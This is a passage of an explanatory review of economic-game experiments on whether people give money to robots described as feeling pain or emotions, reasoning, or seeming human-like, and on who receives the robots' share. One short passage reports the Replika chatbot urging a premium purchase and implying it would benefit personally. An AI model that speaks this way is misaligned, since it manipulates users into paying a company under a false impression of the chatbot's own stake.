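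Lee and colleagues then asked directly about moral standing, with five questions on how wrong it would be to harm the machine or steal from it, whether it deserved compassion and fairness, whether it deserved protection from harm, and how important it would be to protect it once it was obsolete. On a scale from 1 to 7, the description of feeling raised the average from 3.65 to 4.20, and the description of reasoning raised it slightly more, from 3.62 to 4.23. Mind perception theory links being a moral patient with experience, so one would expect feeling to matter more than reasoning for questions about harm and protection.

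However, the two abilities had different effects on how closely participants said they identified with the machine. Describing it as able to feel raised that rating from 2.30 to 3.01, while describing it as able to reason had no detectable effect. People may feel closer to a machine with emotions but think a clever machine deserves protection for another reason, such as its value.

### Emotion in bargaining

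Gratch, one member of the team, had earlier worked on a similar question with de Melo and Carnevale. Their 2014 paper, *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, reports an ultimatum game in which 186 business students made offers to a computer agent with a virtual face. Some faces stayed neutral, while others showed joy at a fair offer, sadness at a somewhat unfair one and anger at a very unfair one. Over rounds two to six, students offered 36.75% of their tickets to the emotional faces and 31.86% to the neutral ones (p = 0.037).

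The students also rated the emotional agents higher for experience, which fits the theory. But they liked those agents more and found them more trustworthy and cooperative. The expressions gave the students feedback on their offers, too. An angry face after a low offer suggests that another low offer will fail, so a selfish player has a reason to offer more.

A second part of the design partly separates fear of rejection from generosity. De Melo and colleagues told half of the students that the agent would throw a die to decide whether to accept. The size of an offer then could not affect whether it was accepted, so a selfish student should have offered nothing, much as in a dictator game. These students still offered 31.5% to the emotional faces and 27.1% to the neutral ones. This gap of 4.4 percentage points is close to the one for agents that made their own decisions, which suggests that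 fear of rejection was not the whole explanation. But the gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so on its own it is weak evidence about generosity.

Lee and colleagues objected that the 2014 work had confused expressing emotion with having it, since a player can smile strategically without feeling anything. Their own descriptions therefore separated what the machine felt from what it understood about emotional expressions.

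Their participants played an ultimatum game straight after the dictator game, with the same machine. They offered 10.32 tickets to a machine that could feel and 8.35 to one that could not. They also offered more to a machine that could reason (10.04 tickets) than to one that could not (8.63). Both effects were significant, and neither detectably depended on the other. The pattern held when the team adjusted for what each person had given in the dictator game. The motives are harder to identify here, because people may expect an emotional machine to reject an insulting offer out of anger, so raising an offer to half of the tickets could reflect caution as much as concern.

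The team's second study found a clearer gap between rated concern and material generosity. Participants had up to six minutes to negotiate with a robot over clocks, records, paintings and lamps. The robot's description and chat messages indicated whether it could feel or reason, but its bargaining strategy never changed. The robot that could feel earned no more points than the one that could not, although participants sent it more happy emojis and rated its moral standing almost a full point higher, at 4.03 against 3.08. They seem to have been friendlier to it, which suggests that people can say a machine deserves compassion and still bargain with it just as hard. The higher ratings weren't necessarily insincere, because the team had encouraged hard bargaining by telling participants beforehand that the highest scorer would get $10.

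### Individual differences in Leiden

Experimenters can also leave out the description and test whether people who see a machine as more human give it more. De Kleijn, van Es and colleagues tested this with 136 participants, nearly all of them psychology students at Leiden University, in *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior* (2019). Anthropomorphization means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human.

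Each student sat opposite one of four opponents: a woman working with the experimenters, a small robot with a head and large eyes, a six-legged, spider-like robot, or a laptop. The machines did not move or speak. The student divided €10 in a dictator game, played eight rounds of the ultimatum game and then answered two questionnaires about the opponent. One question was whether the opponent could feel emotions, and others were about abilities such as talking and perceiving objects. The experimenters paid out 18.75% of the winnings, so the dictator game was worth at most €1.88. Because only 16 of the students were men, the experimenters analyzed only the 120 women's data.

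The women gave the human opponent 45.4% of the money and the robot with a head 34.2%, a significant difference (p = 0.037). This robot received the least of the four opponents, so the laptop also got more than a third on average. De Kleijn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the students expected the robot to move, as they had seen it do in the media and around the university, and found its stillness uncanny.

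How much a student anthropomorphized the opponent did not significantly predict her transfer in the dictator game (p = 0.183), but it did predict her offers in the ultimatum game (p = 0.013). The paper's title reflects this result by contrasting strategic with altruistic behavior. However, the published statistics imply correlations of only about 0.12 and 0.23, a difference that could easily arise by chance among 120 people. The ultimatum game also measured behavior more reliably because it used eight offers instead of a single transfer, and the team acknowledges that a one-shot dictator game is noisy.

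If the correlation of 0.12 was positive, the true value could be between slightly below zero and about 0.30. The correlation may come partly from including the human opponent, because the analysis pooled all four groups and the students anthropomorphized the woman most. The study therefore gives little support to a link between anthropomorphism and giving, but it can't exclude a weak one.

A smaller study from the same laboratory did find a link. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, 53 people moved their heads in time or out of time with a robot, did a reaction task beside it and then played a dictator game for sums between €2 and €20. Moving together had no detectable effect on transfers, but people who anthropomorphized the robot more gave it a larger share, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42 in three of the four comparisons. The correlations between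 transfers and perceived agency, 0.27 and 0.22, were not significant. But they were not far below the others, and 53 people are too few to establish that they were really weaker, so the study is only weak evidence for the theory that experience is what matters for giving.

A true correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 would be compatible with both Leiden results, although only one was statistically significant. How human the robot seemed would then explain 4% to 9% of the variation in what individuals gave. This is far less than the 91% that Oudah and colleagues reported for the averages of six faces, but it is probably a better guide to individual behavior. However, the estimate concerns anthropomorphism in general. A student could score a robot highly because it seemed to perceive objects and understand language, without thinking that it felt anything.

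### A robot with an empty battery

Two Japanese experiments showed people a robot in trouble before asking them to give. The first, *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2021), used an animated video of two robots arranging tables and chairs. One robot, its battery nearly empty, stops working and beeps while its eyes and ears flash red. In the helping scene, the other robot shares its power.

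The researchers placed this scene at either the beginning or the end of the video to test the peak-end rule, the idea that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Some participants also saw a version in which the second robot ignored the first and kept working. Afterward, 136 people saw a picture of the robot that had run out of power and stated how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give it.

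People who saw the helping scene last gave 512 yen on average, and people who saw it first gave 409 (p = 0.039). The confidence interval for the 103-yen difference is about 5 to 200 yen, so the effect could be trivial or very large. Also showing the selfish robot made no detectable difference.

The experiment by Hang and colleagues does not show that participants felt sorry for the robot, because the researchers neither varied nor measured whether people thought it could feel. Everyone saw the battery run out, and only the timing of the rescue in the video varied. Watching one robot help another may have reminded people of a norm of helping, and the reminder may have worked better when it was recent. Many participants said the robots made them think of their coworkers or their own daily behavior, which is consistent with this explanation.

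In the follow-up experiment, reported in *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2022), 128 people watched the same kind of rescue through the eyes of either the robot that needed help or the robot that gave it. They then divided an imaginary 1,000 yen with another participant and, separately, with a robot. Those who had taken the view of the helped robot gave more to the robot (p = 0.029).

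The researchers concluded that the viewpoint affected generosity toward the robot but not toward the other participant (p = 0.07 for the latter). However, the two effects were nearly the same size, at 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations, so the video may have made people somewhat more generous to everyone. It is also unclear which video changed people's giving, because everyone watched one before giving money. Four people who saw the helper's view wrote about threats such as robots replacing workers, compared with one who saw the other view. Perhaps watching a capable robot at work made some people less generous. Only seven participants mentioned anything the team classed as empathy, and they were split almost evenly between the videos.

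These experiments raise the possibility that people give to a robot because they think it needs something. If so, saying that a robot feels pain might increase transfers by implying a need. But a robot can also have needs without feelings, such as needing electricity when its battery is empty. To separate the effects of need and feeling, researchers could describe one robot that feels pain but lacks nothing and another that feels nothing but is about to run out of power.

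### Why the emotion and pain experiments disagree

The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Oudah and colleagues are the most directly comparable, because both used a dictator game and combined a description of feeling with a description of thinking. They differed in several other ways.

| | Emotion experiment | Pain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Feels emotions and reacts to other people's | Can feel pain |
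| Thinking | Advanced AI, logic, reasoning about emotions | Can plan and control itself |
| Picture | None mentioned | A robot's face |
| Participants | 202, with one description each | 150, with an unclear number of descriptions each |
| Stakes | Tickets for a $10 lottery | A cash bonus |
| When feeling raised transfers | Only without reasoning | With or without planning |

The most obvious explanation, that pain and emotion are different reasons to give, is incomplete. Pain is bad for whoever has it and invites relief, while a machine that "feels emotions" might be happy and not need help. A description of emotion should therefore have a weaker effect than a description of pain. But emotion doubled transfers to the machine that could not reason, which is not a weak effect. The explanation also doesn't show why the ability to reason would cancel the effect of emotion but not the effect of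 pain.

The wording may explain this result. Lee and colleagues described their reasoning machine as understanding how its emotional expressions affected other people, so some participants may have pictured a manipulator that displays feelings to get what it wants. The pain experiment described planning and self-control, which sound more innocent. If suspicion were the main cause, though, people should have been especially wary of the machine that understood emotional expressions and felt nothing, but they gave it 6.62 tickets, well above the 3.96 they gave the simple machine with no feelings. Suspicion could still have reduced giving to the machine that could both reason and feel, but it can't explain all the results.

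The pictures might explain why the simple machine received so little. In the pain experiment, even the robot that could neither feel nor plan had a face. In the emotion experiment, the corresponding machine was a simple program with a list of things it could not do, and participants may have struggled to think of it as a recipient. Adding either ability would then raise transfers a lot, and adding the other as well would raise them only a little more, which fits Lee and colleagues' four averages well. A researcher could test this by giving their machine a face and checking whether transfers to the simplest version rise.

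The number of descriptions each person saw could also matter. Someone who reads about only one machine has to judge it as a whole, and may not think about what it would be like without feelings. Reading about four robots in turn makes it obvious that "capable" sometimes becomes "not capable", and people may settle on a rule such as giving an extra 10% to any robot that feels pain. Such a rule would produce the pattern in the pain experiment, where planning makes no difference. If Oudah and colleagues did show each person several descriptions, this is probably the most important difference between the designs.

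The low stakes are a less promising explanation. People tend to give more when little money is involved, but playing for five cents should raise transfers to all four machines. Low stakes would not explain why the ability to feel matters only when a machine cannot reason.

Chance remains a serious possible explanation. Lee and colleagues had about 50 people per description. If feeling really adds two tickets, or 10% of the sum, whether or not the machine can reason, then with a standard error of 1.27 tickets, each half of their experiment would detect that effect only about a third of the time. One significant result and one null result would therefore be unsurprising. An interaction as large as the one they found would still be rare (p = 0.013). But they had predicted only that feeling would raise transfers in the dictator game, not that its effect would depend on reasoning, so the interaction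 deserves more caution than a predicted result with the same p-value.

The two experiments may not conflict. They could both be consistent with a description of feeling that increases giving most when a machine has few other appealing qualities. Suppose that feeling adds three tickets for a machine that cannot reason and one ticket for a machine that can. Both numbers are well within Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals. Such an effect would also fit the published result of the pain experiment, where transfers rose with and without planning. Oudah and colleagues compared the four descriptions as separate groups and reported no test of whether planning changed the size of the effect of pain.

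In Dev and colleagues' 2026 studies, people gave more to robots they thought were more human-like, including when the money was real, although likeability was a stronger predictor. Ratings of whether a robot could feel emotions, think like a human and plan its own actions were so closely correlated that the team combined them, along with physical resemblance to humans, into one index. The studies therefore can't separate perceived feeling from perceived thinking. They also are not replications of the earlier experiments, because the team didn't vary descriptions of either.

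A proper replication would vary pain, emotion and reasoning independently, show each participant only one description and ask afterward what the participant believed. It would also have to be much larger. Individual transfers in Lee and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 6.4 tickets. With that much variation, a study of just one kind of feeling would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that reasoning changes the effect of that feeling by two tickets.

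## What happens to the money a machine receives

Suppose Anna reads that a robot can feel pain, believes it, and sends the robot $3 of her $10. It isn't obvious who gets the money. The robot has nothing to buy, and cash does not relieve pain. If the experimenters pass the $3 to another participant, Anna has given it to a stranger. If they keep it, she has returned part of what they gave her. The data look the same either way. Whether her choice shows concern for the robot depends on where she thought the money would go. A larger replication of the pain and emotion experiments would not resolve this unless the experimenters also told givers who receives the money.

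### Five ways to pay a machine

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments to see how researchers had handled a machine's earnings. They took the experiments from a review by March (2021), *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, which covers games with computer players in general, so the sample includes more than experiments on giving to bots.

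The reviewed experiments fall into five groups. Two paid the programmer who had written the machine's algorithm. Seven paid a "token player", a person who took no part in the game but collected whatever the machine earned. Fourteen told participants that the machine earned the money, and the instructions for one of these described it as "programmed to make as much money as possible for itself". Five told participants that nobody received the money. The other 132, more than four in five, gave participants no information about who received it. The pain experiment may belong in this last group, since Oudah and colleagues do not say in their article what happened to the robots' earnings.

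Researchers can also avoid the problem by giving the recipient an obvious use for the money. In *The effect of conversation on altruism*, which compared conversations through different media, participants were told that their opponent in the dictator game represented an environmental charity. Giving then makes sense whatever the opponent is, but the amount given partly depends on how much participants care about the environment.

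### The same choices with different beneficiaries

Von Schenk and colleagues then tested whether the arrangement matters. They recruited 1,198 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The team analyzed decisions by 899 of them, and the others served as partners or beneficiaries. Each decision maker faced either a human partner or a machine with one of the five arrangements. The "programmer" was one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget.

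Participants made 30 choices between two fixed splits, one of which always paid them more, rather than dividing a sum freely. The team paid out one of the 30 choices at random, so participants had a reason to take each one seriously. The team counted choosing the split that paid the participant less as sharing. The table shows how often participants shared and how many of the 160 earlier experiments had used each arrangement.

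| Partner and beneficiary | Earlier experiments | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | Not applicable | 29.93% |
| Machine, token player receives the money | 7 | 24.31% |
| Machine, programmer receives the money | 2 | 23.51% |
| Machine, no information | 132 | 14.47% |
| Machine keeps the money | 14 | 13.42% |
| Machine, nobody receives the money | 5 | 9.36% |

Sharing fell by about six percentage points when a machine replaced the human partner but a person still received the money. It fell by a further 10 to 15 points when no person received the money. At least three fifths of the total drop therefore came from where the money went rather than from the partner being a machine. Experiments that compare giving to people with giving to bots, without specifying what happens to the bots' share, may mostly measure people's unsurprising preference for their money to reach someone.

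However, these published rates combine results from the dictator game and a reciprocity game. For each arrangement, the team planned for 50 people to play the dictator game and 100 to play the reciprocity game. In the reciprocity game, the partner moves first and either accepts a third split or lets the participant choose between the usual two. Letting the participant choose can be kind or unkind, depending on what the third split would have paid each side. Two thirds of the decision makers may therefore have been returning a favor or retaliating, as well as deciding how generous to be.

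The pooling probably did not create the pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project summary, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, reports that in the dictator game alone, a token player "almost doubles" people's willingness to share compared with no information. The pooled rates differ by a factor of 1.7, so the dictator game seems to show a similar or slightly larger difference.

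The published effect sizes are less reliable than the percentages. The article reports a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.07 for the 5.6-point gap between the human partner and the token player. That would require a standard deviation of about 80 points, but the standard deviation of a quantity that runs from 0 to 100 can hardly exceed 50. A misplaced decimal point might explain the discrepancy.

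Some of the sharing with machines also had little to do with generosity, because the two splits often had different totals and some people seem to prefer a larger total whoever gets it. When no person received the machine's money and the generous split did not have the larger total, only 3% to 5% of participants gave the machine more at their own expense. The team attributes even these choices to confusion or to a wish to look good to the experimenter. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so a preference for larger totals cannot raise transfers. The 3% to 5% is therefore probably a better guide than the rates in the table to how people treat a machine with no beneficiary and no described feelings.

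### The weight of a machine's earnings

The team also used the choices to estimate how much weight participants put on the partner's payoff. In their model, a person's satisfaction with a split is

(1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff.

Someone with a *w* of zero cares only about their own money, and someone with a negative *w* would pay to make the partner worse off. In the model, *w* can differ depending on whether a split leaves the participant ahead of or behind the partner. It can also change after a kind or unkind move in the reciprocity game.

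The weight when ahead matters most for dictator games, because the giver starts with all the money. With a human partner it was 0.35, so each £1 the partner receives adds 0.35 to the participant's satisfaction, while each £1 the participant gives up subtracts 0.65. The participant would therefore pay up to a little over 50p (0.35 ÷ 0.65) to give the partner £1. With a person behind the machine, the weight was 0.24 or 0.25, and participants would pay a little over 30p. In the other three arrangements it was between −0.01 and 0.05, and they would pay about 5p at most.

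When participants were behind, the weight was close to zero for every kind of partner, so they were about as unwilling to enrich a human as a machine. The reward for kind moves, however, followed the same pattern as generosity. It was 0.13 with a human partner and roughly zero with a machine when no person received its earnings or participants had no information.

Averages near zero can conceal people with opposite preferences, so von Schenk and colleagues sorted participants into types. Among those with a human partner, 73% belonged to a type that dislikes being ahead and rewards kindness, and 11% to a type the team calls "spiteful". The spiteful share was 41% when the machine kept the money and 55% when nobody received it, which left the machine no earnings to lose. In these two arrangements, the label probably covers many people who saw no reason to give up money when no person would benefit.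 Few participants gave up money either to benefit the machine or to reduce its payoff, and the model classifies a person who always takes the better-paid split as somewhat spiteful, because a negative weight makes those choices more probable.

### Convenient beliefs

Participants who had no information about what happened to the machine's earnings were about as likely to share as those who knew that the machine kept the money (p = 0.98). When the team asked them afterward what they thought had happened, about 42% said that nobody received the money, and only 4% thought that the experimenter kept it.

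These answers may have been convenient, since keeping money is easier to justify if nobody else would have received it. To check, the team gave the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play and so had nothing to justify. They answered that nobody received the money only 18% of the time (p < 0.001), and that the experimenter kept it 21% of the time. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the players formed self-serving beliefs.

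The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Money that nobody receives stays in the research budget, so "nobody gets it" and "the experimenter keeps it" describe the same outcome. Together, these make up 46% of the players' answers and 40% of the other group's. The published test statistics imply 105 and 154 coded answers, and with numbers that small, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups therefore differed in whether they mentioned that somebody benefits when the money stays in the laboratory, but little in whether they thought it would leave.

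That difference could still be self-serving, since "nobody" is a more comfortable answer than "the people who are paying me". The players gave their answers after they had made their choices, so some may have kept the money because they believed it would otherwise vanish, while others may have kept it first and come to believe this afterward. Only a belief held before the choice would have lowered giving. The two groups also took part in separate studies, with a different assistant sorting the answers in each, which may have contributed to the gap.

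### Money, likes and electricity

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, described a money game to 299 people and asked how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that a player needs or desires money. Average agreement was 25.7 for a bot and 83.1 for a human. (Von Schenk and colleagues cite the same survey with slightly different figures, 25.8 and 82.6.) The ratings for bots had a standard deviation of 31 points, so a minority probably did think that a bot could want money.

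Participants were more willing to agree that a bot behaves *as if* it wants money because someone programmed it that way; their average agreement was 64.6. They gave similar answers about likes on Twitter and about avoiding a ban on Wikipedia. Makovi and colleagues took these answers as a justification for using money in experiments with bots. That justification is reasonable for a trust game, where a player has to predict what the bot will do, but poor for a dictator game, because a bot that only behaves as if it wants money is no better off for having it.

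Makovi and colleagues wrote that altruism is an unlikely reason for sharing with bots, because bots have no use for money. They proposed that people share with bots to show other people that they can be trusted. In their main experiment, people chose whether to split their money equally with a recipient. They knew that another player might punish them for refusing and that a further player would decide how much money to entrust to one of them. About 59% shared with a bot, compared with 86% who shared with a human. Players entrusted 63% of their money to people who had shared with a bot and 27% to people who had refused.

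Two members of this team, Makovi and Rahwan, also worked on the pain experiment, which appeared a year later and used transfers to bots as a measure of altruism. That measure is compatible with the team's earlier position if people have a reason to be altruistic toward a bot described as able to feel pain that they don't have toward an ordinary bot. But the pain experiment then has to show that people gave the money to help the robot, which is hard to show when the robot cannot use it.

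Potinteu, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing electricity over money*, asked 117 people in one study and 310 in another to judge the outcomes of dictator games between a human and a robot. The first study covered money and access to electricity, and the second added food and electronic tools. People approved of sharing electricity more than money. In the second study, they were more inclined to share tools than electricity, and less inclined to share food. Only about 24% of responses across both studies favored sharing nothing.

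The ranking makes sense if people consider what a robot can use, and it suggests that experiments with money underestimate how much people would do for one. But these participants judged an allocation as outsiders, so they gave up nothing by approving it. Approving of sharing electricity also doesn't imply a belief that robots can feel, since phones need charging too. The ranking shows that people adjust a gift to the recipient's needs, as they do both when they care about a recipient and when they maintain a machine.

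### Gifts that bring the recipient nothing

One might reply that a gift can show concern without being useful. People buy flowers for the dead, who get no benefit from them. Similarly, Anna could send $3 to a robot she believes is in pain, even though she knows the money will not help, because keeping it all would feel callous.

People give even when their gift changes nothing for the recipient. In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), Crumpler and Grossman let students choose a charity and promised it $10. Each student then received another $10 and could pass any of it to the charity, but the experimenters reduced their own donation by a dollar for every dollar the student gave, so the charity would get $10 whatever the student did. (In the last session, both sums were $15.) Someone who cared only about the charity's income would have kept everything. Among the 102 students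 who showed that they understood this, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the sum. Economists call the motive "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving itself.

These gifts did benefit the experimenters, however, because each dollar given saved them a dollar. To find out how much this mattered, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, repeated the design in Southampton and added a decision in which students could give part of £10 directly to the experimenters. The students gave the experimenters about as much as they gave the charity under Crumpler and Grossman's rules. Kindness to the experimenters could therefore explain some of the apparent warm glow, but not all of it. Tonin and Vlassopoulos estimated from the students who gave the experimenters nothing that warm glow alone accounted for gifts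 of at least 22% of the sum when the charity decision came first.

When nobody collects a bot's earnings, money given to the bot goes back to the experimenters. Few givers seem to think of this. Makovi and colleagues had assistants read 3,833 participants' explanations of their decisions, and only one participant connected a bot's welfare with that of the experimenters. Confusion also does not seem to fully explain why people share with machines. In *Kindly Confused?*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) found in two studies that "social" variables predict who shares money with a computer, which would be surprising if the sharers had merely misunderstood the game.

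The charity experiments show that useless gifts are common, but they only partly support the reply about robots. The students were giving to a cause they had chosen, one that helps real people. Their warm glow may also have come from feeling generous rather than from regard for the recipient. In the closest test with machines, nobody received the money, and sharing fell to 9.36%. If people often gave to machines purely to express regard, that rate should have been higher. But von Schenk and colleagues never described their machine as able to feel, so their participants had little regard to express.

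### What a sentence about pain could change

The description of pain might raise transfers because givers care about the robot's suffering, but also because it changes what they believe happens to the money. Some givers may suppose that a robot in pain can use what they send, and others may suspect that a "robot" with feelings is really a person. If the description led 30% of givers to believe that a person would receive the money, when they had previously thought nobody would, the sharing rates in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment imply a rise of about 4.5 percentage points (0.3 × 15), even if no giver cared about the robot.

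Outside the laboratory, people may also be confused about who benefits from their money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, which its makers sell as a caring companion, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that it did not benefit personally from the payments. A user who thinks Replika has feelings may pay partly for its sake, although the money goes to a company.

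Beliefs about where the money goes can also be self-serving. Givers who want to keep the money can tell themselves that it would otherwise go to nobody, which is easier to accept when they are told that the robot cannot feel pain. Telling them that it can feel pain may remove this excuse. Transfers would then rise because givers' beliefs about the money had changed, but moral concern would still be involved, since people who feel no obligation to a robot do not need an excuse for giving it nothing.

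Researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying both the description of pain and the destination of the money in the same experiment. The table shows whether the description should raise transfers under each explanation.

| What givers learn about the money | Changed beliefs about who benefits | Wish to help the robot | Wish to express regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
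| Another participant receives it | No | No | Possibly |
| It pays for a repair that stops the pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody receives it | No | No | Yes |

The money would have to be real, because people dividing an imaginary sum can also imagine it going wherever they like. Dev and colleagues also found that offers to robots differ between real and hypothetical stakes.

The existing experiments offer a rougher test. If the description of pain worked mainly by making the robot seem able to use money, a description of planning should have worked at least as well, since spending money takes planning. In the pain experiment, describing the robot as able to plan did not raise dictator game transfers. This counts against the idea that givers were thinking about how the robot would spend their money. They may still have suspected that a robot with feelings was really a person. Lee and colleagues'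 results fit the spending explanation a little better, because their unfeeling machine received more when it could reason, although reasoning may also have made it seem more like a person.

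## Real money, a choice not to give, and robots compared with objects

How much people give a robot also depends on the version of the dictator game. Dev and colleagues showed students the same eighteen robots in several versions. On average, the students gave almost half of the sum when the money was imaginary, about a third when it was real, and less than a fifth when they could first say whether they wanted to give anything. In a doctoral thesis, *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games* (2026), Dev reports that once giving has a real cost, people treat robots no differently from rocks. Participants in these experiments were not told that a robot could feel pain, so the results show only how giving varies without that claim.

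### The same robots with imaginary and real money

Dev and colleagues ran four studies with a total of 451 students in India and the Netherlands. The studies used photographs of commercially available robots, including the robot dog Aibo, the surgical robot DaVinci and Sophia, which has a lifelike human face. Each student rated every robot on twelve sliders and decided how much of ₹250 or €10 to give it.

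| Study | Students | Money | What the students decided | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222, India | Imaginary | How much to give | 48% |
| 2 | 84, both countries | Imaginary | How much to give | 48% |
| 3 | 70, both countries | Real | How much to give | 35% |
| 4 | 75, both countries | Real | Whether to give, then how much | 18% |

One of the sliders asked whether the robot could feel emotions, which might itself have made students more generous. To test this, the team had about half of the students in Study 1 rate each robot before deciding how much to give, and the rest afterward. Students who rated first gave 46.9% and those who rated afterward gave 49.6%, with no detectable difference, so the question does not seem to have raised transfers. In the later studies, everyone rated the robots first.

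In the studies with real money, the team picked one of the 18 decisions at random and paid the student whatever they had kept in it. A Dutch student who gave €3.50 to every robot would therefore end up with €6.50 instead of €10. But giving €1 to a single robot cost less than 6 cents on average, because each decision had only a one in 18 chance of counting.

Transfers were 11 percentage points lower with real money than with imaginary money (p = 0.009), with a margin of error of about 8 points. (The paper gives the Study 3 average as 35% in one place and 37% in another.) The team did not randomly assign students to real or imaginary money, because each version was a separate study with its own participants. But Studies 2 and 3 were otherwise very similar, so money is the most likely reason for the gap.

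Randomized experiments with human recipients have had more complicated results. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, randomly assigned 1,195 British participants to divide real money, imaginary money, or money that only one in ten of them would receive. With £1 to divide, the three groups gave similar amounts. When the team repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, those with real money became more selfish, while those with a one in ten chance of payment, an expected stake of 50p, still behaved much like the group with imaginary money. The Dutch students had a similar expected stake for each robot, about 56 cents, but they gave less than students with imaginary money had, perhaps because they were certain to be paid for one of their decisions.

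People may also not realize that "imaginary" money won't be paid. In a study of 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only about 30% understood they would not be paid when the instructions called the payment "hypothetical", and 10% did when the instructions asked them to imagine a situation. Dev and colleagues' wording, "If you were given ₹250", is closer to the second version. Students doing a class activity have less reason to expect a payment than people on a website for paid studies, but if some did expect one, the true effect of real money is larger than 11 points.

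Students gave 35% when the money was real, which is above the meta-analytic averages for human recipients. But all the recipients in these four studies were robots, so nobody knows what the same students would have given a person.

### Asking whether before asking how much

In a dictator game, the giver is usually asked how much they want to give. They can answer zero, but the question makes giving sound normal. In Study 4, Dev and colleagues first asked, "Would you like to give money to this robot?" Students who answered yes then entered an amount, and those who answered no went on to the next robot. The possible payments were the same as in Study 3, but the average transfer fell by about half, and the median fell to zero.

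The 18% average must include the refusals, although the paper describes it as the average among those who chose to share. The median was zero, and people who have just agreed to give money do not usually enter zero. Students agreed to give in 38.8% of the decisions, so when they did, the average gift was about 46% of the sum (18 ÷ 38.8). The same calculation gives roughly 53% for the Indian students and 42% for the Dutch ones. People who gave anything therefore tended to give about half, so the 18% average describes neither the givers nor the refusers well.

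In the team's statistical model, the extra question reduced the odds that a student gave anything by 98%. For a typical Indian student and a typical robot, the estimated probability of giving something fell from 97% to 38%. Studies 3 and 4 also had separate participants, and Study 4 had a larger share of Dutch students, who gave less. But if the two countries counted equally, the Study 4 average would still be only 19%.

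Some givers also take the chance to avoid giving when the recipient is human. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes experiments in which some people who share money in an ordinary dictator game prefer to skip the game when they can take the full sum without playing. Some will even pay to skip it. The comparison with Study 4 is loose, because a student who said no to a robot was still playing the game. Still, the drop from 35% to 18% should not be attributed to the robots, because a study with human recipients might have found a similar drop.

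The students tended to give something to all eighteen robots or nothing to any of them. Most seem to have decided whether to give based on their attitude to giving money to robots in general. If they had judged what each robot could feel, we would expect many of them to give to Sophia but not to a surgical machine.

### Liking a robot and thinking it can feel

Students still transferred different amounts to different robots. Dev and colleagues combined their twelve questions into three indices and tested how well each predicted transfers in Studies 2 to 4, which together had 229 students and 4,122 decisions. The likeability index covered how much students liked the robot, how friendly and how creepy it seemed, and whether they wanted to touch it or have it. The social function index covered whether they would let it vacuum, cook or look after their family. The anthropomorphism index included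 whether they thought it could feel emotions, plan and think like a human, and how much it looked like one.

Likeability had a standardized coefficient of 0.34, and anthropomorphism and social function had 0.13 each. This means that a robot rated one standard deviation more likeable received 0.34 standard deviations more money. Transfers had a standard deviation of about 35% of the sum, so the increase was about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 points for the same increase in anthropomorphism or social function. The three indices differed more in how strongly they predicted whether people gave anything at all. The odds of a gift were almost eight times as high with one standard deviation more likeability, almost three times as high with the same increase in social function, and only 1.3 times as high with the same increase in anthropomorphism.

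The anthropomorphism index cannot isolate perceived feeling. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Behavioral-economic Games with Commercially Available Robots* (de Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee, 2024), comes closer because it asked 361 Indian engineering students the same twelve questions and tested each one separately. The table shows how much more of an imaginary ₹250 students gave when they chose the highest answer to a question instead of the lowest.

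| Question | Difference in transfer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Would you want to have this robot? | 42 |
| How much do you like this robot? | 37 |
| Does this robot think like a human? | 25 |
| Can this robot plan its own actions independently? | 23 |
| Can this robot feel emotions? | 20 |

Answers to eleven of the twelve questions were positively related to giving (the exception was creepiness), and of these the question about emotions had the weakest relation. The margin of error on the 20 points is about 5, so that question's exact place near the bottom of the ranking is uncertain. But perceived feeling was clearly a weaker predictor of giving than wanting to have the robot, which is strange if transfers measure concern for the recipient. Some students may have treated "how much would you give this robot" as a question about how much they valued the robot.

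Perceived feeling could still be important despite these results. A robot that seems to have emotions may also seem friendlier, and people may therefore like it more. If so, holding likeability constant would remove part of the effect of perceived feeling. But the analysis that produced the 20 points did not hold likeability constant, so some of them may reflect liking alone. Only an experiment that varies what people believe about the robot's feelings can separate the effect of perceived feeling from that of liking.

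### Robots and rocks

All of these averages are hard to interpret because they aren't compared with how much people would give an object that nobody thinks has a mind. If students give robots 18% of a real sum but would give such an object 18% too, the transfer cannot be evidence of concern for robots.

Dev's thesis compares robots with objects as recipients. IIT Delhi's *PhD Seminar* notice (2026) lists the thesis for presentation in August 2026 and names Mukherjee, who also worked on the four robot studies, as supervisor. According to its abstract, Dev ran four studies and a pooled analysis with Indian participants and with British and other Western European participants. The recipients included humans, robots, computers and "non-social objects", and the studies varied whether the stakes were real.

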